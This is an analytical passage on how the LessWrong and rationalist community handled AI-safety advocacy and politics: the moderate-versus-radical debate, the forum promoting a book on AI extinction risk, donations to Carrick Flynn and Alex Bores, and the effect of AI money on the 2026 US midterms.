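Shlegeris argued that moderates and radicals reason differently because they address different audiences. Moderates mostly talk to company staff who know a great deal about AI, notice bluffs and attack weak steps in an argument. Moderates often learn from these staff and can add caveats without losing their attention. They don't need to go viral or ally with activists who want something else, and they make specific requests, so they can see whether anyone acts on them. Radicals address politicians and the public, who know little about AI and pay attention only briefly. Shlegeris thought that many radicals had grown sloppy as a result and now "engage as soldiers for their side of an argument". Yudkowsky, an ally of the radicals, had made the same complaint about others years earlier.

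He conceded that moderates do become too friendly towards AI companies and that working inside one carries substantial risks. He also conceded that better conditions for reasoning are not a strong reason to think the moderates' strategy is right.

Yudkowsky replied that moderates are "selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things". He gave two examples from the circle around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work: a report by Ajeya Cotra, whose median date for human-level AI was about 2050, and Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of a 5% risk of catastrophe. Others pointed out that Cotra's report dated from 2020, not 2021. They also noted that Carlsmith's 80% figure, which Yudkowsky had described as the chance of anyone trying to build AI agents, was the chance of strong incentives to build a more narrowly defined kind of system. Yudkowsky accepted the corrections. One commenter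 added that Cotra had given roughly a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2040. If Yudkowsky's own median in 2021 was about 2040, as another member's reading of him suggested, their forecasts were not far apart.

As someone pointed out, his reply also only partly addressed Shlegeris's argument. Shlegeris was defending a moderate strategy, which a person can pursue while holding extreme beliefs. Still, the examples suggest that an intelligent and well-informed circle can settle on the estimates that sound most reasonable to its members.

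Other replies weakened his case more. One compared the moderate's approach to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. Nearly every advantage Shlegeris listed would apply even more to a physicist, so the moderate may reason well only because he has chosen an easier question, such as how to get a company to spend a little more on safety rather than how to change AI governance worldwide. Another commenter observed that moderates get their feedback from company staff and learn from it to accept whatever the staff assume. Habryka's example from 2022 supports this, because the academics who received the distorted versions of alignment were experts too. A third thought friendliness had the strongest influence, since it is hard to see people one knows and likes as doing harm.

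Shlegeris agreed that moderates are less free to criticise the companies in public. He said this affected the group's reasoning more than his own, because he could still speak bluntly in private. It is a considerable problem for outsiders, who cannot check criticism they never hear. When someone asked whether his approach had worked, he pointed to companies that were researching AI control (safeguards meant to hold even if an AI is working against its makers) and to some extent planning to use it, though the questioner suspected they would have done so anyway.

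In its communications strategy, MIRI had made the opposite complaint, that moderation leads people to say less than they believe. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that various officials in Washington shared the pair's concerns but could not solve the problem unless far more officials, in the US and elsewhere, became involved. Private agreement does little to involve them. Another post from September 2025, carried by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), asked safety researchers to say openly that a saner world would coordinate not to build such dangerous AI yet.

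These arguments concern different failures. One is that a moderate who understands the subject well may tell the public too little. The other is that a radical may say everything he believes but rarely meet anyone able to correct him. One commenter suggested avoiding both by arguing for radical measures to expert audiences, such as the leaders of Anthropic. Lisa Thiergart had leaned toward a similar approach in her dissent from MIRI's change of strategy.

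### The book and the home page

LessWrong soon had to decide how far the forum should support a campaign. While Yudkowsky and Soares's book was available only for pre-order, the site's team redesigned the home page around it, with a dark background and a large banner. One member did not object to people reading the book, but he thought that the design endorsed its message and that the forum was valuable because it was neutral ground for discussing ideas. He also disliked seeing the site advertise a commercial product. Another member suspected that the promotion would discourage sceptics of AI risk from joining.

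Habryka answered that the site constantly promotes opinionated writing, including posts he disagrees with. He had read a preview copy and judged the book on its quality, and he would have been glad to do something similar for a well-written book that reached the opposite conclusion. He was most bothered that readers could not yet judge it for themselves. His colleagues were less sure that the decision had been neutral. One estimated that it was 80 to 95% ordinary promotion of good writing, and said the rest might reflect the team's agreement with the message. Another, who had worked on the banner, said that it used up some of the site's standing as a place without advertising, but that the subject was important enough to justify this. Critics had suspected this kind of reason, which appeals to the importance of the cause.

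In September, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, posted *Statement of support for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He believed that most LessWrong members accepted the book's thesis but that a visitor would never guess it, because the front page rewards interesting posts and so filled up with criticisms and nitpicks. He wanted to create mutual knowledge, so that members who accepted the thesis would know that others did too. His model was the 2023 statement on extinction risk that the heads of AI companies had signed. Instead of signing, readers clicked "agree" or "disagree" on a comment stating that the thesis was "likely, or at least all-too-plausibly right".

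The main critic replied that "support" for a book means nothing outside a political contest, and that he wanted LessWrong to remain a place "to think, not fight". He thought the 2023 statement had worked because the public defers to AI experts. He argued that hardly anyone but its own members defers to LessWrong, so a show of support there would mainly persuade other members to join in, and each new supporter would add to the pressure. Shapira answered that outsiders do care what LessWrong members think, and that finding out what a group believes is part of thinking. They moved closer to agreement when the critic said he would gladly upvote a neutral survey that quoted several claims from the book and asked for probabilities. He later added that he had no objection to political coalitions if people built them elsewhere.

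Shapira was right that discussion threads are a poor guide to what members believe, because people choose whether to comment and mostly do so when they disagree. In a thread under *The title is reasonable* (2025), someone urged critics of the book to also say that the status quo was insane. One critic replied that he rarely did, for the same reason he didn't go around repeating that 2+2=4. Such threads are good evidence of what the arguments are, but not of how many people hold each view. Shapira's poll could not measure that either, because its readers had chosen to open a post called a statement of support, and both someone who thought extinction fairly unlikely and someone nearly certain of it could agree with its wording.

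### Arnold's rule for rallying posts

The moderator Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, tried to define which advocacy was acceptable on LessWrong in *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*, his December 2025 proposal for organising rationalists politically. He thought it fine to argue that a candidate or project would have good or bad consequences, or to discuss what people may acceptably say on the forum. He objected to posts "trying to change what is socially acceptable to think/say on LessWrong", and listed Shapira's statement among those that made him wary. He admitted that the difference could be subtle and that he had not consulted the rest of the team.

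Shapira's post is a harder case than Arnold's list suggests. Shapira doesn't say that dissent is unacceptable, and his poll is about a question of fact. But he gives no new reason to believe the answer, and the post could change minds only by showing members what other members think. If that makes disagreement more awkward, the post does what Arnold objected to, although an honest survey with the same result would have much the same effect. The difference is that Shapira said in advance which result he hoped to show.

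The home page fits the rule no better. Arnold wrote about posts, not banners, but this banner promoted a thesis before readers could examine the argument for it. It also reached everyone who opened the site and came from the people who set its rules. The home page was probably the more likely of the two to make a sceptic feel unwelcome. Arnold's distinction is useful for judging what members write, but it should also cover what the moderators promote.

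Going into 2026, LessWrong allowed both political advocacy and political analysis but gave them different amounts of attention. According to Arnold, members could publish posts that rally people to a cause, but moderators would keep them off the front page and would not select them for wider promotion. If a post seemed bad for the site's culture, he wrote, "we might yell at you". Posts that analyse a political question had a better chance of promotion, although moderators have disagreed about the principle. One approach reserves the front page for writing that will still matter in a few years, which excludes most political news without a special rule for politics. At least one moderator thought politics needed its own rule.

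## Donations, candidates and party politics since 2022

While LessWrong's moderators kept most political posts off the front page, some members gave thousands of dollars to candidates. MIRI's charitable status bars it from backing anyone for office, so individuals and separate committees supported Carrick Flynn, who ran for the US House of Representatives in Oregon in 2022, and Alex Bores, who ran in New York in 2025 and 2026. Both men lost, but donors had much better reasons for backing Bores.

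### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Flynn belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and overlaps heavily with the rationalists. He campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. Most of his financial support came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of the movement's richest donors. A commenter quoted in *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* put the total at $13 million.

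Raymond Arnold, the LessWrong moderator, also gave to Flynn, "feeling kinda skeezy about it", as he recalled in *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*. He had heard that Flynn was an effective altruist and would therefore be good to have in office. He more or less agreed, but would not have defended the donation in public. Money was so plentiful at the time that he heard people say outright that anyone who claimed to care about the right causes could get some. He acknowledged that others may have known more about Flynn than he did.

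Flynn lost the Democratic primary by a wide margin to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. Afterwards one commenter pointed out that political scientists generally doubt that campaign donations have much effect. Another thought it was well known that money cannot "brute force election results" and suspected that Bankman-Fried's approach had crowded out better ones.

*Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, written by a supporter, said Flynn had faced unfair criticism and many obstacles outside his control. It urged anyone planning a similar post to get feedback from other effective altruists first, so that the post would reflect the community's ideals to outsiders. This advice is understandable just after a defeat, but it discourages blunt criticism when donors most need to hear what went wrong.

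### Alex Bores in New York

Donors could judge Bores by his work as a state legislator. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, which would require developers of the largest AI models to follow a safety plan and report safety incidents. The version the legislature passed also barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The governor signed an amended version in December 2025.

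*Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (Neyman, 2025) made the case to donors on 20 October, the day Bores entered the race. Eric Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning and estimated how much additional donations would help. The district is safely Democratic, so only the primary mattered, and Neyman put the chance that Bores would lose it by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%. He guessed that $300 of advertising would gain one vote. By that estimate, an extra $300,000 would gain 1,000 votes, enough to reverse such a narrow defeat, and would raise Bores's chances by 1.6 percentage points, at about $190,000 per point.

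Early donations also impress the unions and politicians who are deciding whom to endorse. Neyman therefore counted a dollar given on the first day as worth $2.50 given in 2026, which lowered his estimated cost to about $75,000 per point. He then raised the estimate to $85,000 because Bores's opponents might spend more if he were well funded.

He also estimated how much a Bores victory would reduce existential risk. He thought the chance of an existential catastrophe would be about 5 percentage points lower if the US government made generally wise decisions about AI than if it made unwise ones. He attributed 10% of the government's influence to Congress and guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. After doubling the product to allow for higher offices Bores might later hold, he arrived at a reduction in risk of about 1 in 5,000.

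Neyman said that the first calculation was much more precise than the second, though he had no good source for the cost of a vote. The second depends on the guess of 2%, which is more than ten times what each of the 535 members of Congress would have if influence were shared equally. Tom Smith, who volunteered for Bores, recalled distrusting earlier arguments for electoral work because the numbers seemed to come from poorly documented models that he had no time to examine. Neyman published his steps, and a member of the EA Forum set out to check them in *Epistemic Spot Check*, which argues that more people should check one another's estimates.

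Neyman advised some readers not to give. Political donations are public, and he believed the Trump administration was probably rejecting some job applicants who had donated to Democrats. He thought a junior policy researcher who had never donated and might want a federal job should probably not donate. He also apologised for asking people to decide within a day whether to give $7,000, the legal maximum. He wrote that those who needed longer should wait, although he expected their money to do about 20% less good.

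Bores raised $1.2 million that day, apparently a record for a House candidate. *The AI midterms have already begun*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, suggested this was partly because AI safety advocates are often wealthy and care a lot about their cause. Many commenters on LessWrong said they were giving the maximum.

In November a super PAC called Leading the Future made Bores its main target. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. This one supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

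Two months before the primary, Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chances to 30% in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (Neyman, 2026), partly because the attack advertisements had brought Bores favourable news coverage. He thought Leading the Future mainly wanted to frighten other legislators by taking credit for Bores's likely defeat. So much money was going into the race that he now expected $3,500 to gain about five votes, down from his original estimate of 12. After a reader noticed an apparent conflict with the October figures, Neyman expanded his explanation.

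Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026, by 39.1% to 35% according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him, but the super PACs supporting him spent far more. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million for him, while AInauten put the total from committees on his side at $19.26 million.

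Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres, so AI safety advocates lost less than they would have if an opponent of regulation had won. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of victory. Calvin supported Bores, and the millions Public First spent could also explain much of Bores's rise.

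At Neyman's April rate of about $700 a vote, closing a gap of 3,000 votes would have taken another $2 million. One more $7,000 donation would not have changed the result, but Neyman had only argued that each donation would slightly improve the odds. One defeat is very weak evidence against his estimate, because he always thought Bores was the underdog.

### Arnold's plan for an honest political bloc

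Arnold gave Bores $7,000, with fewer misgivings than he had felt about Flynn. In December 2025 he used the two donations to explain how rationalists might build a political bloc, meaning a system that coordinates many people to produce a political result. He expected the bloc to support ordinary Democrats and Republicans, not to become a party.

Arnold explained in the comments that something like it already existed. Over the previous year, people had organised several waves of donations to candidates, each aiming to coordinate hundreds of donors. The organisers made their case in shared Google documents and sent private messages to thousands of people they knew. They avoided publicity because rivals who learned of a plan could work against it. Arnold thought these networks were competent and wanted them to develop ways of staying honest.

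Arnold was particularly worried about what he called mutual reputation alliances, in which people recommend one another and keep quiet about one another's faults. A donor needs to hear from people who have worked with a candidate to judge whether the candidate will keep promises. Those people often belong to such an alliance or fear retaliation, and may talk only if nobody can trace the information to them. A donor who hears only praise therefore can't tell whether the candidate is good or the critics are keeping quiet. Arnold thought the same pressure spreads to the people raising money, who learn not to question the story or embarrass a source.

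A bloc with money would also attract grifters. Anyone can claim to believe in AI safety, so Arnold wanted evidence that would be hard to fake. His lowest acceptable tier was for candidates who merely made sense in private conversation, ideally with a recommendation from someone who had caught impostors before. He gave more weight to a public promise to pass a bill on AI risk, because people could later hold the candidate to it. The best candidates would have suffered politically for a principle, passed a useful law and shown no sign of sociopathy.

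Arnold also wanted different people to judge candidates and rally donors, since rallying often requires a more partisan frame of mind. The evaluators would share their findings privately during a discreet fundraising drive and publish them afterwards so others could assess their judgement. He wanted them to work as individuals because people in an organisation feel pressure to protect its reputation. Public prediction markets, where people bet on future events, could give odds on whether a candidate would keep a promise and show which evaluators were good at predicting betrayals. He was unsure how to protect evaluators from libel suits.

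Arnold did not trust Bores's advocates to have noticed if Bores were a sociopath. But Bores had passed the RAISE Act, the bill looked reasonable, and other people's analysis suggested that money would help him win. Those reasons were enough for Arnold, and they were much better than the one he had for supporting Flynn. Bores was also an easy case because the most important evidence was public. The evaluators would matter more for a newcomer like Flynn, who had no legislative record, but they would have to rely on the private assurances that Arnold trusts least.

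Commenters doubted several parts of the plan. One thought politicians face few consequences for breaking their word. Another replied by citing Britain's Liberal Democrats, who pledged in 2010 to oppose higher university fees, joined a government that tripled them, and fell from 57 seats to 8 at the next election. Voters may also have been punishing that government's austerity. When someone asked who would watch the evaluators, Arnold answered that readers would spot-check their published reports. Those checks would not help anyone who had to decide during the discreet phase, when the money is most useful.

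Another commenter warned that people can be equally honest and still want incompatible futures. The commenter added that single-issue movements often split over which party to work with, or join one and lose their independence. They cited the Sierra Club, an environmental group that they said moved left after an internal fight over immigration and damaged environmentalism's standing on the right.

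### Whether to join a party's side

In November 2026, the former manager of Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York urged LessWrong to learn from the populist left. In *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026) argued that AI safety is a fight against corporate power because any rule strong enough to reduce extinction risk would also reduce AI companies' profits. The post therefore warned advocates not to expect help from OpenAI or Anthropic once serious limits are under discussion. It also linked extinction to more familiar grievances, such as AI systems that deny people health benefits or replace their jobs, because rules on these would cut the same companies' profits.

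This is a good explanation of why companies would resist a halt, but it does not show that advocates should build their coalition on the left, because conservatives can also want to restrain large companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, won his June primary for the Utah state Senate after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

Some advocates want to work with partisans on both sides. Garrison Lovely (2026) argued on 30 November, in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, that when a partisan takes up a popular cause, the partisan looks better and the cause looks no worse. Donald Trump had retreated on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis under fierce partisan criticism. The criticism hurt him because both policies were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock surveillance cameras, many people on the right said they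 disliked him but agreed. Lovely wanted donors to fund groups on the right as well, and thought only pressure of this kind could move Trump, whose consent any pause in AI development might require.

His examples show that partisan criticism can work when most people already dislike a policy. They are less informative about superintelligence, because many voters have not yet formed detailed opinions on it and may follow their party. *The current AI strategic landscape* compares the emerging conflict to the conflict over climate change and warns that advocates will be in a lot of trouble if AI becomes a left-right issue.

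Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favour) using their votes and public statements. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Safety had therefore not yet divided Congress by party, although the closely related issue of data centres had.

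Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, gives the strongest argument against a populist campaign. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht), he warns that simplistic messages would probably dominate such a movement and push policy towards misguided or unworkable proposals. He also fears that voters who already support safety rules would start to associate those rules with a manufactured campaign.

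Leicht's example in *The Flood* is a draft bill that offered real safety gains in exchange for overriding many state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan. According to Leicht, the advertisements left out the bill's safety merits and linked its override of state laws to murders and school shootings. Reasonable people could oppose the bargain, but a campaign that mentions only its drawbacks fits Yudkowsky's description of arguments as soldiers.

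The numbers in Congress also favour working with both parties. The morning after the midterms, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that Democrats might hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. To pass a bill, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and then Trump's signature. A formal treaty of the kind MIRI wants would need 67 votes, including 11 Republicans, and would have to survive later changes of government. A reader of Transformer argued that a purely left-wing movement will not persuade a right-wing administration.

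People can also influence laws without supporting candidates. ethanelasky argued that the AI bills before Congress were not yet prominent or polarised enough for their wording to be settled. He had heard, for example, of draft conditions for licensing AI evaluators that might exclude METR, a leading nonprofit in that field. He suggested that researchers spend a few hours preparing a short memo and then talk to their own representatives' staff. This requires expertise but not party loyalty, so it suits rationalists better than most campaign work, though it depends on legislators already wanting to act.

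### The 2026 midterms

AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited by Stan. Leading the Future launched with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". According to Hashim, this was the only competitive race that Leading the Future entered in the general election.

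Supporters of AI regulation did better. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that Tomorrow Together, a committee supporting candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money. Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

But Democrats won almost everywhere that November, including in states where few people had expected them to. The committee may also have chosen candidates who would have won anyway, and six races are too few to rule that out. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, so its count of winners would be equally weak evidence that money made a difference. Most Republicans whom either side supported in the closest races lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI money.

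Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the time it published were strong supporters of AI. The figure means little without knowing what share of the Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts were also strong supporters.

Polls suggest that AI played a small role in how people voted. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote. In another poll, cited by Hiscott and Hendrycks, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The two results are compatible because voters in the second poll could give several reasons, and more of them cited corruption and the cost of living. The clearest votes on the subject were local ballot measures, in which voters rejected data centres in 40 of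 41 cases. But people can oppose a data centre because of its water use or their electricity bills without worrying about superintelligence.

Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argued that a small group of intense voters can still swing elections. He may be right, as single-issue voters on guns and abortion have sometimes done so, but the midterm results don't show how much was due to such voters and how much to the national swing to the Democrats. Even so, Hashim expected members of Congress to fear Leading the Future less. Neyman had anticipated this in April, when he wrote that legislators would treat a one-point win very differently from a one-point loss, though he thought they would be wrong to. Such reactions give safety groups a strong incentive to claim more credit for the midterms than the evidence supports.
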